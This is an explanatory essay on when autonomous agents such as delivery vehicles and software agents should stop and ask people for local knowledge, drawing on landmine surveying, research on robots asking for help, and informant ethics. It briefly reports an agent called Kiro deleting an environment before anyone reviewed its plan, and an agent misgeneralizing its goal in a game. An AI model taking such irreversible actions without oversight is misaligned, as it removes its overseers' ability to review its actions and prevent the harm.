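Clearance can also show that surveyors are marking too much land. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* describes a fictional country where deminers find no mines in over 60% of the clearance tasks they complete in five years. The national authority accepts that thinly scattered mines make surveying hard, but still questions the quality of the surveys and sets out to improve them. The Monitor reported real cases of such overestimates.

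When deminers search land that has no mines, the mistake may be in the boundaries surveyors drew rather than in what villagers told them. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* describes these boundaries as often only a "best guess" and, historically, much too large. For example, a villager who says a hillside has mines is right even if they are all in one corner.

The share of marked land that proves safe also differs from the false-alarm rate, which here would be the share of safe land that surveyors mark as suspected. Suppose a district covers 1,000 square kilometres and surveyors mark 10 of them. If 0.2 square kilometres of the marked land is contaminated and the rest of the district is clean, 98% of the marked land is safe. But the district has 999.8 square kilometres of safe land, and surveyors marked only 9.8 of them, or about 1%. When a hazard is rare, most warnings can be false even if informants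 wrongly warn about very little of the safe land.

Surveyors learn much less about the hazards they miss than about false warnings. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* acknowledges that people will find explosives where nobody suspected any, perhaps because surveyors overlooked women, children or marginalised groups who knew about them, or because a landslide moved them. The note does not estimate how often this happens. An estimate would be difficult to make, because deminers do not generally test land that surveyors have cancelled. A mistake is discovered only when someone who uses the land finds an explosive or has an accident. Even then, GICHD says that finding a single item would not generally call for a review of the decision to cancel the land.

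### What an agent can copy

A software agent that is about to delete an apparently unused database could proceed much as a survey team does. It would read the documentation first and then ask the engineers who built or used the database, including any who have since moved to other teams. It would ask them separately, before a senior colleague gave an opinion. It would also check their answers against the access logs, which might show that a program connected that morning to a database everyone believed was unused. It would record what it had checked even if it found no problem, so that the next agent could see why the database was judged unused.

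Deminers dig where people have warned of mines, so they discover which warnings were false. But a vehicle that heeds a warning takes the detour and never finds out whether the culvert would have held. It does test every reassurance it acts on, which can be very expensive when the reassurance is wrong. To learn how reliable warnings are, the deployer would have to send someone to inspect some of the places its vehicles avoided.

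The cancellation rules do not suit hazards that come and go. Mines mostly stay where they are, so each time someone ploughs a field, they test it for the same danger. But a hundred safe crossings of a culvert in dry weather are weak evidence that it is safe after two days of rain.

Surveyors also have much more time than the vehicle, which has only a few minutes with a farmer. GICHD expects that a team may need several visits to gain people's confidence, although it warns that repeated visits to the same informant can cause "survey fatigue". Villagers who help the team may get their land cleared, whereas the farmer gains nothing from the delivery. It would also make no sense for the vehicle to hold a village meeting to avoid a 10-unit detour.

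On a regular route, the deployer could send an employee to meet the farmers before deliveries begin. A visit costing 200 units would add only 2 units to the cost of each trip if the vehicle later used the route 100 times.

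## When an agent should stop and ask

If the deployer has not sent anyone to meet the farmers in advance, the vehicle has to decide at the start of the track whether to stop and ask. Stopping delays the delivery and interrupts the farmer, so the answer has to be worth the delay and interruption.

### The value of asking

The value of asking is the expected loss that an answer would save, before subtracting the cost of the question. At the culvert, with a 2% risk of failure, the vehicle's best choice without an answer is the detour, which loses 10 units. Suppose the farmer can tell it for certain whether the culvert will hold. In 2 cases out of 100 the answer is no, and the vehicle goes round and loses 10. In the other 98 it crosses and loses nothing. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units, so asking is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. If the question costs 2 units, the vehicle should ask. (An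 informant who is sometimes wrong is worth less, as discussed below.)

The same calculation works for any estimate p of the chance of failure. Without asking, the vehicle's expected loss is 1,000p if it crosses and 10 if it goes round, and it chooses the option with the smaller loss. With a perfect answer, its expected loss is 10p. The value of asking is therefore min(1,000p, 10) − 10p.

| Vehicle's estimate of the risk | Choice without an answer | Value of asking | Ask, if a question costs 2? |
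|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Cross | 0.99 | No |
| 0.5% | Cross | 4.95 | Yes |
| 1% | Either | 9.9 | Yes |
| 2% | Go round | 9.8 | Yes |
| 50% | Go round | 5 | Yes |
| 90% | Go round | 1 | No |

An answer is most useful when the vehicle estimates the risk at 1%, where it has no reason to prefer either route. An answer is of little use to a vehicle already nearly certain, because it will probably not change what the vehicle does. If asking means a loss of 2 units, it is worthwhile when the vehicle estimates the risk at between about 0.2% and 80%.

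The first row of the table shows how a vehicle can wrongly decide not to ask. If it takes "open" on the map as good evidence of safety, it might put the risk at 0.1%. It then expects to lose 1 unit by crossing and values an answer at only 0.99, so it drives on without asking. The arithmetic is correct, but the real risk is 2%, so crossing loses 20 units on average. Asking would have cut that to 2.2, counting the question itself. The farmer could have told the vehicle about the weak edge, but because nobody had recorded it, the risk looked too low to justify asking.

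A more careful vehicle would allow for hazards missing from the map. Suppose the deployer has learned that 10% of farm tracks have a serious unmapped hazard, and that culverts on those tracks fail 20% of the time after rain. The vehicle's estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, and the answer is again worth about 9.8 units. The vehicle cannot get the 10% figure from this track's map, so the deployer has to inspect other tracks and count how many have serious hazards that their maps left out.

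### Asking when the agent is unsure

Many researchers have designed robots to ask for help when their uncertainty is high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a well-known early system for robots that plan with large language models. It addresses cases such as an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

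The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probabilities it gives to the five answer letters serve as scores. Language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the scores into a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

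To calibrate the method, the researchers collect practice scenarios, typically 400, and label each with the correct step. For each scenario they calculate 1 minus the model's score for that step, so a high number means that the model did badly. Suppose they want the set to contain the correct step 85% of the time. They sort the 400 numbers from low to high and take the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that number is 0.9, the robot will keep every step that scores at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in a new scenario. When only one step remains, the robot carries it out. When several remain, it asks a person to choose. (The researchers also make a small correction so that they can reuse one set of practice scenarios.)

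In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the planner chose a correct plan in 62% of trials without help. With KnowNo, it chose correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which adds options until their scores reach a fixed total, needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favour answer options labelled D and E, KnowNo still met its target by asking for help in 86% of trials.

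But KnowNo would probably not ask the farmer. If the map shows an open track and doesn't mention a weak edge, the planner might score "cross" at 0.97 and "go round" at 0.02. Only "cross" passes the threshold of 0.1, so the vehicle crosses without asking. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the model's text input covers the objects in the environment, and that they did not consider people supplying information about what the robot observes. Their robot asks what a person wants, but the missing information here is about the ground.

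Better practice scenarios might not fix this. The deployer could include culverts with hidden weak edges and have someone who knew about them label the correct step, but a hazard in 2% of scenarios fits within a 15% allowance for error, so the threshold might not move. If the deployer allowed only 1% error, the threshold would fall to about 0.02 and the vehicle would ask at nearly every culvert. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so picking up the wrong snack counts as much as losing the vehicle.

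Later work improves the calibration but doesn't remove this problem. When a model is overconfident, conformal prediction compensates by keeping too many options, so the robot asks too often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses the excess questions by having the model list what the person might have meant, and how likely each meaning is, before it scores the options. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed. This could catch a hidden hazard that makes a task fail, but only if the test runs include that kind of hazard.

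A video game experiment shows how late an agent's own uncertainty can appear. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, where the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tended to jump past it and carry on to the right-hand wall. The researchers then tried five measures of uncertainty, letting the agent ask an expert for its next move whenever its choice of action looked uncertain.

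All five did better than getting no help. But the agent mostly asked at the wall, after it had already passed the coin, and it rarely asked when it met the coin in an unexpected place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. A detector for unusual scenes did about as well as random asking at best.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more asking policies directly on the test levels, which a real deployer could not do. A policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy given only the agent's internal representation of the scene asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. They concluded that the agent did not represent the coin at all. It had never needed to in training, because running right was enough.

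This result comes from one small game, and larger models may represent more of their input. But the vehicle could be in a worse position than the game agent, because the coin was visible on the screen, while a weak edge may look like any other edge until it gives way.

### How many questions safety requires

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved how far an agent can cut down on questions and still be safe. At each step in their model, the agent meets a new situation and either acts or consults a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these chances is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own.

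The mentor always answers and follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. The agent never observes how risky its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. It also needs some way to apply an answer elsewhere, and for this Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that, for some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

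|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Even with all this, in the general case, if an agent's questions become an ever smaller share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This means the agent could be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The only alternative is to keep asking at a steady rate for ever.

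The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without a question. Those sections contain about 900,000 steps, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of those steps. Each wrong guess reduces the chance of surviving that step by only 0.0025% on average, but the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 wrong guesses is roughly 1 in 77,000.

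An agent can avoid this negative result if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that an agent could learn from examples if mistakes did no lasting harm. Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and an adversary must be unable to choose the situations too precisely. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in a family can vary. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the family can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules like "go round if more than so many millimetres of rain have fallen" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule sends the vehicle round at 10 millimetres and across at 30. The proof of the negative result allows every combination of actions.

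Under this condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's choice differs from the mentor's answer. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights up to date. Before acting, it compares the current situation with earlier ones where the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks if even the closest is too far away. Weighting the policies this way makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining ones small.

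The farmer's knowledge looks more like the hard case than the easy one. A general rule about rain would be learnable, but people on site are useful largely because they know the exceptions, such as which of two similar culverts has a bad edge. An answer about one culvert may reveal nothing about the other. Yet the two would be close together by any measure the vehicle can compute, so after asking about one, it would wrongly treat the other as familiar. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can measure the relevant distances correctly. The vehicle cannot, because its data doesn't show how the culverts differ.

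In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must also do their task well in settings where a single action can permanently change which situations they can reach. They acknowledge that the method needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and that a mentor may not always be available. The rate of questions also falls very slowly when describing a situation takes many measurements. With 10 measurements and a million steps, the bound still allows about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors.

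### Preparing for the worst plausible case

An agent can also be cautious by planning for bad possibilities that it considers unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It keeps only the most likely models, enough to cover, for example, 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. If it estimates that a mentor could do considerably better, it will probably let the mentor decide, and it always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

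Cohen and Hutter proved that if this agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event. One possible model matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops permanently once the event happens. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so the agent has no reason to consider it less likely. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the model on its list, and therefore avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The designers do not have to describe the event in advance. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its rate of asking falls to zero.

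Enough pessimism could get the vehicle out of the trap. Suppose it gives a 99.9% probability to a model in which the culvert is sound and 0.1% to one in which it will collapse. At 95% pessimism, the vehicle only has to consider enough models to cover 95% of its belief. The first model is enough, so the vehicle ignores the second and crosses. At 99.95%, it must consider both models, and crossing has a worst-case loss of 1,000 units, so it goes round or consults a mentor. But it would do the same at every culvert it thinks has a 0.1% chance of collapse, and most of them are sound.

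The theorem also requires the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers, and nobody can compute the full method for realistic sets of models. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. For a delivery vehicle, extreme pessimism would mean taking the detour every time.

### Triggers that do not need self-doubt

Both theories rely on a mentor who is always available, and their safety guarantees are only as good as the mentor's judgement. A farmer may be away, or may know this culvert well but not the next bridge. If the vehicle spends 2 units looking for a good informant, the search is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding one is above 2 ÷ 9.8, or about 20%. If it finds nobody, it has no new information and should not treat the failed search as reassurance. It should take the option that it can still reverse,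 which here is the detour.

An agent that is wrongly confident will not look for local knowledge. The deployer therefore needs triggers that make the agent stop and ask based on facts it can check, regardless of how risky it thinks the task is.

A first visit is the simplest reason to stop and ask. The vehicle can check the fleet's log to see whether any vehicle in the fleet has crossed this culvert before. Asking on a first visit is a crude version of asking in unfamiliar situations, and it also fits Cohen and Hutter's idea of respecting precedent. The log has to include the weather, so that the first crossing after heavy rain also counts as a first visit. For a software agent, a first visit could be its first change to a particular database.

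Another trigger is a step that the agent cannot undo, such as driving on to the culvert or deleting a database that has no backup. A deployer can list many of these actions in advance. Such a list might have stopped Kiro from deleting an environment before anyone had looked at the plan. But sending an email is irreversible too, and an agent that asked before every email would be useless, so the trigger should also require that the possible loss be large.

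To judge whether a record is too old to rely on, an agent should compare its date with what has happened since. If the culvert was last inspected before the last flood, the vehicle should ask, however good the inspection was. Age alone is a poor guide, since a ten-year-old map of a hill is probably still right and a week-old map of roadworks may not be.

The vehicle can also watch for signs that local people avoid a place. Tyre tracks may swing away from one edge, or every car may take the left lane under a bridge, as in Atlanta. In software, an agent might notice that engineers always copy a certain table before editing it. Such signs are ambiguous, as mine surveyors know from fields that villagers leave empty. Even without interpreting them, the agent has a reason to ask, because they suggest that someone nearby knows the explanation.

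Some hazards will not set off any of these triggers. The CoinRun result suggests adding a few random questions, as the algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell does. If the vehicle asked at one in fifty crossings that looked safe, the deployer would gradually learn how often its maps leave something out. That would supply the 10% figure in the earlier calculation.

Triggers will cause needless questions, but they can still be worth using. Suppose a trigger fires at some culverts where the true risk is 2% and at others where it is 0.1%, and the vehicle would otherwise cross them all. On average, asking saves 17.8 units at each higher-risk culvert and wastes 1.01 at each lower-risk one. The trigger therefore breaks even if about 1 in 19 of the culverts where it fires is higher-risk.

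### When many agents need the same person

So far the penalty for asking a question has always been 2 units. That may be reasonable for one vehicle and one farmer, but the penalty rises when many agents need the same person's attention.

Waymo's cars sent a sudden spike of confirmation requests on 20 December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo said it had set up these checks early in its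 deployment "out of an abundance of caution," according to IoT Insider.

Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the cars all had the same reason to ask at the same time. The triggers described above have the same weakness. After heavy rain, every culvert in a district counts as a first visit in wet conditions. If fifty vehicles then call one support centre, and the wait raises the penalty for asking from 2 units to 12, the penalty exceeds the 9.8 units that asking is worth. A vehicle should check the current waiting time before it joins the queue, and go round if the wait is too long.

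Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse how several software agents should share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search the records for it, ask the person, or do other work that does not need it. They treat delay, searching, interrupting the person and answering as separate burdens.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the answer is on record with probability r, and each search finds a recorded answer with probability s, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability rs(1 − s)ᵏ ÷ (1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ). With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% after one failure and about 2% after five. When the agent should ask depends on how bad it is to interrupt someone. In one example, an agent with no other work should ask immediately if an interruption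 is as bad as 1.5 periods of delay or less, after one failed search if it is as bad as 3 periods, and after three if it is as bad as 8.

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work. They conclude that nobody should judge agents only by how rarely they ask. The delivery vehicle could likewise ask about the culvert while it is still driving towards the track, so that waiting for the answer causes almost no delay.

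The order in which the person should answer depends on the whole queue. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an urgent task has a 75% chance of being answered from records and a less urgent one has a 10% chance. With only these two in the queue, the person should answer the urgent task first. If a third task arrives that only the person can help with, the less urgent task should go first, because the urgent one will probably be answered from records, leaving the person free for the third. A score calculated separately for each task can't account for this. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and on 864 simulated sets of tasks it cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

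The model assumes that each agent knows what it is missing, which is the hard part at the culvert. It also assumes that agents respond sensibly to the downside of asking, and language models may not. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models kept asking for help even when it was certain to lower their score, and several asked more often when a small penalty was introduced. All seven did ask more when they were less confident. A deployer would do better to have ordinary code weigh the benefit of a question against its downside than to leave this to the language model's judgement.

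Bystanders could relieve some of the pressure on a support centre. Farmers are spread across a district much as the culverts are, so fifty farmers could answer fifty vehicles at once. But the farmers' time does not appear in the deployer's accounts. If the deployer counts only its own staff's time, its vehicles will ask farmers far too often.

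## Whom to ask, and what they are owed

The farmer is nearest to the culvert, but the vehicle could also phone whoever maintains the track or stop a walker coming the other way. These people differ in what they are likely to know, how easily the vehicle can reach them, and whether they have any duty to answer.

### Operators, residents and passers-by

Operators know how a site should work and which faults people have reported, and answering questions is part of their job, but they are often somewhere else. Alarifi, Silaghi and Rahil, in *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, point out that human supervision is expensive, and that when a robot gets stuck, its supervisor may be absent or busy with other robots.

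Residents and people who work nearby, such as farmers, have seen the place in all kinds of weather. They have no duty to help, and an agent that keeps coming back will keep asking the same few people, because they stay in one place.

Passers-by have no duty to help either, but Alarifi and colleagues prefer to ask them because they are nearby and because this takes some of the burden off supervisors and regular occupants. Their robot only needed someone to open a door, which almost anyone can do, whereas a walker on holiday may know only how high the water in the culvert was five minutes ago.

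At the culvert, a perfect answer is worth 9.8 units. The value of asking someone is therefore 9.8 multiplied by the chance that they will answer and by the chance that they know. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that people who don't know will say so.

| Person | Chance of answering | Chance of knowing | Value of asking | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
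| Operator, by phone | 95% | 60% | 5.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Farmer in the next field | 50% | 80% | 3.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Passing walker | 25% | 10% | 0.2 | 2 | −1.8 |

The vehicle should ask the farmer first. If the farmer won't answer or doesn't know, phoning the operator is still barely worthwhile. Stopping the walker is not. Even if every walker answered, the question would be worth only about 1 unit, because a walker has a 10% chance of knowing.

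### How strangers respond to robots

Researchers have mostly measured whether people will help a robot, and much less often whether the helpers are knowledgeable. In an early experiment, people who had never met Cero, a fetch-and-carry robot for office workers with impaired mobility, were asked to help it. Some were willing, depending on the situation and how busy they were.

The Autonomous City Explorer (ACE), a robot in Munich, had no map or GPS and relied on strangers for its whole route to Marienplatz, the central square, about 1.5 km away. *Robots asking for directions* (Weiss and colleagues, 2010) describes how passers-by showed it the way by pointing and by marking a spot on a still image. *Robot Navigates City by Asking for Directions* (Zyga, 2009) reports that ACE arrived after about five hours and 38 people. (Alarifi and colleagues give the time as two hours, perhaps for a different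 run.) It had been making good progress until 21 curious people stopped to look at it in a busy pedestrian area, so a crowd can slow a robot down without telling it anything useful.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites about 100 conversations started by the robot ACE, of which 36 ended with directions.

People may be more willing to help a robot when they can see the person operating it. Liang, Ricci and colleagues, in *I Can’t Help Myself!* (2025), drove a robot by remote control around two university buildings and asked people the way to places 2 to 20 metres away, such as lifts and water fountains. In some sessions the robot's screen showed the driver's face. In others it showed only a sound wave, and software made the driver's voice robotic, so the robot seemed to act on its own. People gave directions in response to 34 of 51 requests (67%) when the screen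 showed a face and 34 of 151 (23%) when it didn't.

Liang and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a rejection, along with "no", "I'm sorry" and silence, so the 23% does not measure willingness alone. When people were in groups, it was also harder to tell who had refused. In one case, a person hid from the robot while a companion chatted with someone else, and the companion then answered the question. The most hostile reply, an obscenity followed by a wish that the "evil robot" would die, came from someone looking at the driver's face.

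Some people offered more than the robot asked for, such as walking it to its destination. They did so in 26% of cases when the robot's screen showed a face and in 3% when it did not. In 47 of the 68 sets of directions, a gesture supplied something essential that the words left out, as when a person pointed and said "Yeah, that way". An agent that kept only a transcript of the farmer saying "stay off that side" would have no record of which side the farmer meant. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the directions were right.

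People can be less likely to help a robot when others are nearby. *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, reports this effect in two experiments with 401 and 616 participants. The same effect is familiar from cases where a human needs help, and it suggests that an agent should ask one person directly instead of appealing to a group.

Yu and colleagues wanted to let curious people volunteer help without making anyone feel obliged. They built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and had it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it, on a university campus in Sydney. A pair of lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. Researchers controlled the robot remotely, and later added a waving flag and then a beep.

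In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped 29 times. Based on average foot traffic at the three sites, roughly 13,000 people walked past. Nearly everyone who looked through the lenses went on to help, which Yu and colleagues contrast with the many people who turned ACE away. But the people who looked had already shown an interest, whereas ACE approached people who had not. A vehicle that needs an answer within minutes is much more likely to get one by asking someone directly.

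Of the 21 interviewees who noticed the robot and left, nine had not realised that it needed help, three were in a hurry, and nine understood that it might be stuck. Of these last nine, five thought of it as someone else's property and three felt unqualified to step in. Those who felt unqualified matter most to an agent looking for local knowledge, because a farmer may also assume that a driverless vehicle needs an engineer. The vehicle can correct this by saying that it is asking about the track, not about its own machinery.

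### Predicting who will help

An agent that works in one building or on one route meets the same people repeatedly and can learn whom to approach. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey studied how available and willing the occupants of an office floor were to help a robot, which could then go and find them. According to Alarifi and colleagues, occupants were willing to help with all three of the robot's tasks, whether the request was large or small. But Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that Rosenthal's research also found that about 37% of occupants noticed the robot asking for help but did not interact with it, and that office workers were less willing to help a robot that asked often.

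Nanavati and colleagues then modelled these effects in an online game. Each of the 140 players took the role of an IT administrator hurrying between rooms in a virtual office, where a mail robot sometimes asked to be led to a room. Across 1,260 requests, players led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, they helped wrongly or by mistake.

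The model gives the probability that a person helps as 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ), where

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

How likely a person is to help a robot depends on how helpful they are compared with the average, how busy they are, and how often the robot asked for help in recent encounters. Busyness is the time their next task needs divided by the time they have. An average person with free time helps 49% of the time. At a busyness of 1/7, which is moderate, this falls to 24% if the robot asked in one in five recent encounters and to 11% if it asked in all of them. At 1/3, the figures are 7% and less than 1%.

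Differences between people are even larger. Among people who are moderately busy and rarely asked, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average helps 78% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less helpful than average helps 3% of the time. The robot cannot observe how helpful a person is, so it starts by assuming the average and revises its estimate after each response.

Nanavati and colleagues tested the model on 100 new players and found that a robot using it asked for help less often than two simpler versions, without getting less help. Over 20 encounters, the robot with the full model asked 7.8 times on average, got help 3.8 times and was refused 3.9 times. A robot that ignored differences between people asked 9.6 times, got help 3.3 times and was refused 6.4 times. One that ignored how busy people were asked 10.4 times, got help 3.5 times and was refused 6.9 times.

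But the model predicts who will help and doesn't predict who knows the answer, so an agent that relied on it alone might keep asking an obliging new colleague and avoid the short-tempered engineer who built the system. Nanavati and colleagues also warn that their robot could burden women disproportionately, citing research finding that women tend to be more helpful, or that others expect them to be. They suggest penalising the robot for repeatedly asking the same person. The agent should also estimate what each person knows, partly from their job and partly from how accurate they have been before, which is discussed below.

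### Finding the person who knows

Often the first person an agent asks does not know the answer but knows who might. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) simulates an agent that follows such referrals to write a description of a company data table, including what each column means. A language model plays every employee in the simulation.

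The agent starts with the table's name, its column names and the company's organisation chart, but no record of who talks to whom informally. It first questions a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy, to avoid burdening managers. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, scores the result out of 10, lists what is missing, and decides whether to continue with this employee or try another. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent puts that colleague at the top of its list.

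In each simulated company, one employee initially knew everything about the table. Zuin and colleagues simulated the spread of that knowledge with a model adapted from epidemiology, in which people pick up separate facts from their contacts and become less likely to pass them on over time. By the time the agent arrived, many employees might each know something about a few columns.

In 820 of 864 simulations, or 94.9%, the final description mentioned every column. The agent had the column names from the start, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Another language model rated the descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 4.4 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence.

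The agent often did well without reaching the one expert. It reached the expert in 48% of simulations with 20 employees and 14% of those with 200. An agent can therefore learn a lot from people who each know a little. However, the agent in the simulations contacted employees about 9 times on average in the smallest companies and 36 times in the largest, counting repeat visits. Thirty-six interruptions for one table would be hard to justify in a real office. The average fell from 36 to 15 when employees in the simulated companies had many informal contacts with one another.

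Real employees may be away, protect a colleague, or refer the agent to someone just to annoy that person. Zuin and colleagues have begun trying the method with staff at their own company, Kunumi, and report better documentation in preliminary results.

At the culvert, if the farmer does not know, the vehicle would only need to ask who last repaired the track. Before approaching that person, it should ask whether it may mention the farmer, because "your neighbour says you did the repair" can start a quarrel.

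### What a deployer owes informants

Informants should be free to refuse. The agent should accept a bystander's first "no" and leave, not ask again in a way meant to win pity. When Yu and colleagues added the flag and the beep, they worried that nudging people to help a commercial robot could turn into manipulating them into unpaid work. An operator does have a duty to answer questions about the site, but can still say "not now" when busy with something more urgent.

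The agent must not make a request that puts someone at risk. People may do more than it asks. In the Sydney study, four people cleared the robot's path by hand and two pushed it forward. A farmer trying to help might step onto the weak edge to test it, so the vehicle should say that it is asking only for information. Some risks are social, as when an agent asks a technician in front of a manager whether the safety checks really happen.

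Informants also need to know who is asking and why. Liang and colleagues found that a face was associated with almost three times the rate of help, so a deployer might be tempted to put a human face on the screen when no human is there. That would be a lie, and people who found out would have good reason to ignore the next robot. A deployer can honestly show a face if a real employee is on the line.

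People can also form false beliefs that no one intended. Four people in Sydney said they had helped partly because they thought doing so would train the robot's algorithm, but researchers were driving the robot. An agent that does not learn from people's answers should say so if the subject comes up.

Alarifi and colleagues offer some evidence that people want this information. Their robot asked 45 passers-by to open a door, and 19 did. All 45 then filled in a questionnaire. Among those who had not helped, 73% wished the robot had said more about its abilities or what it would do next, compared with 32% of those who had helped. Those who had not helped may have been justifying their refusal, so this doesn't prove that an explanation would have changed their minds. At the culvert, the vehicle could explain itself in one sentence: "I am a driverless delivery vehicle, and I want to cross here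 if the track is safe."

Privacy is harder to respect, because agents have good uses for personal details. A robot using Nanavati and colleagues' model outside a game would have to recognise individuals and remember how often each had helped. Office workers might agree to that, but a vehicle on a public road would be keeping a file on how helpful strangers are, and it can ask its question without one.

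Before passing the farmer's warning on to others, the vehicle should ask the farmer's permission and leave out the name. Even without a name, "a local farmer" identifies the informant if only one farm borders the track, and the council may still send that farmer a bill for the culvert. Other vehicles need only the warning, when it was given and whether it was first-hand. If the farmer agrees, the deployer can keep the farmer's contact details separately in case someone needs to check.

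Finally, people who answer may be owed credit or pay. Yu and colleagues warn that companies may come to expect free labour from the public. One favour hardly needs payment, but the farmer might get the same question from every vehicle after every storm. Suppose the deployer pays 1 unit per conversation, which raises the cost of asking from 2 units to 3. Asking is then worthwhile when the vehicle estimates the risk at between about 0.3% and 70%, instead of between 0.2% and 80%. Payment would therefore rule out few useful questions, and it would make the deployer count the farmer's time as a cost. The fee should be the same for a warning, a reassurance and "I don't know", so that nobody earns more by inventing an answer.

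### Workers who may be replaced, and people who object

People who share what they know with an agent may be helping to replace themselves. An employee who has explained every odd column in a database has given the company one less reason to keep them. The same is true of a pump operator if an agent uses several months of their objections to learn what a failing bearing sounds like.

Some local knowledge is hard to use up in this way. The farmer's warning is about one culvert in one season, so the vehicle will need to ask again when conditions change. But this will not reassure the pump operator, whose job a deployer may cut once the agent seems good enough, even if it is not. Some people in the Sydney study enjoyed being needed, and one said it showed "I'm still valuable", but they were passers-by whose jobs did not depend on the robot.

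An agent can reasonably ask any operator about immediate danger, such as whether a pump is safe to run today. But before the agent records months of an operator's judgements, the deployer should say whether it plans to automate the job and agree on terms with the operator, which might include pay or a guarantee of other work. Workers who suspect a hidden plan to automate their jobs have good reason to hold back, and they may leave out hazards.

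Others object to the machine being there at all. On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot on a pavement in Philadelphia. According to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), the robots had been in the city since March, and she had been regularly blocking them. Police asked her to let this one finish its delivery and arrested her for disorderly conduct after she repeatedly refused.

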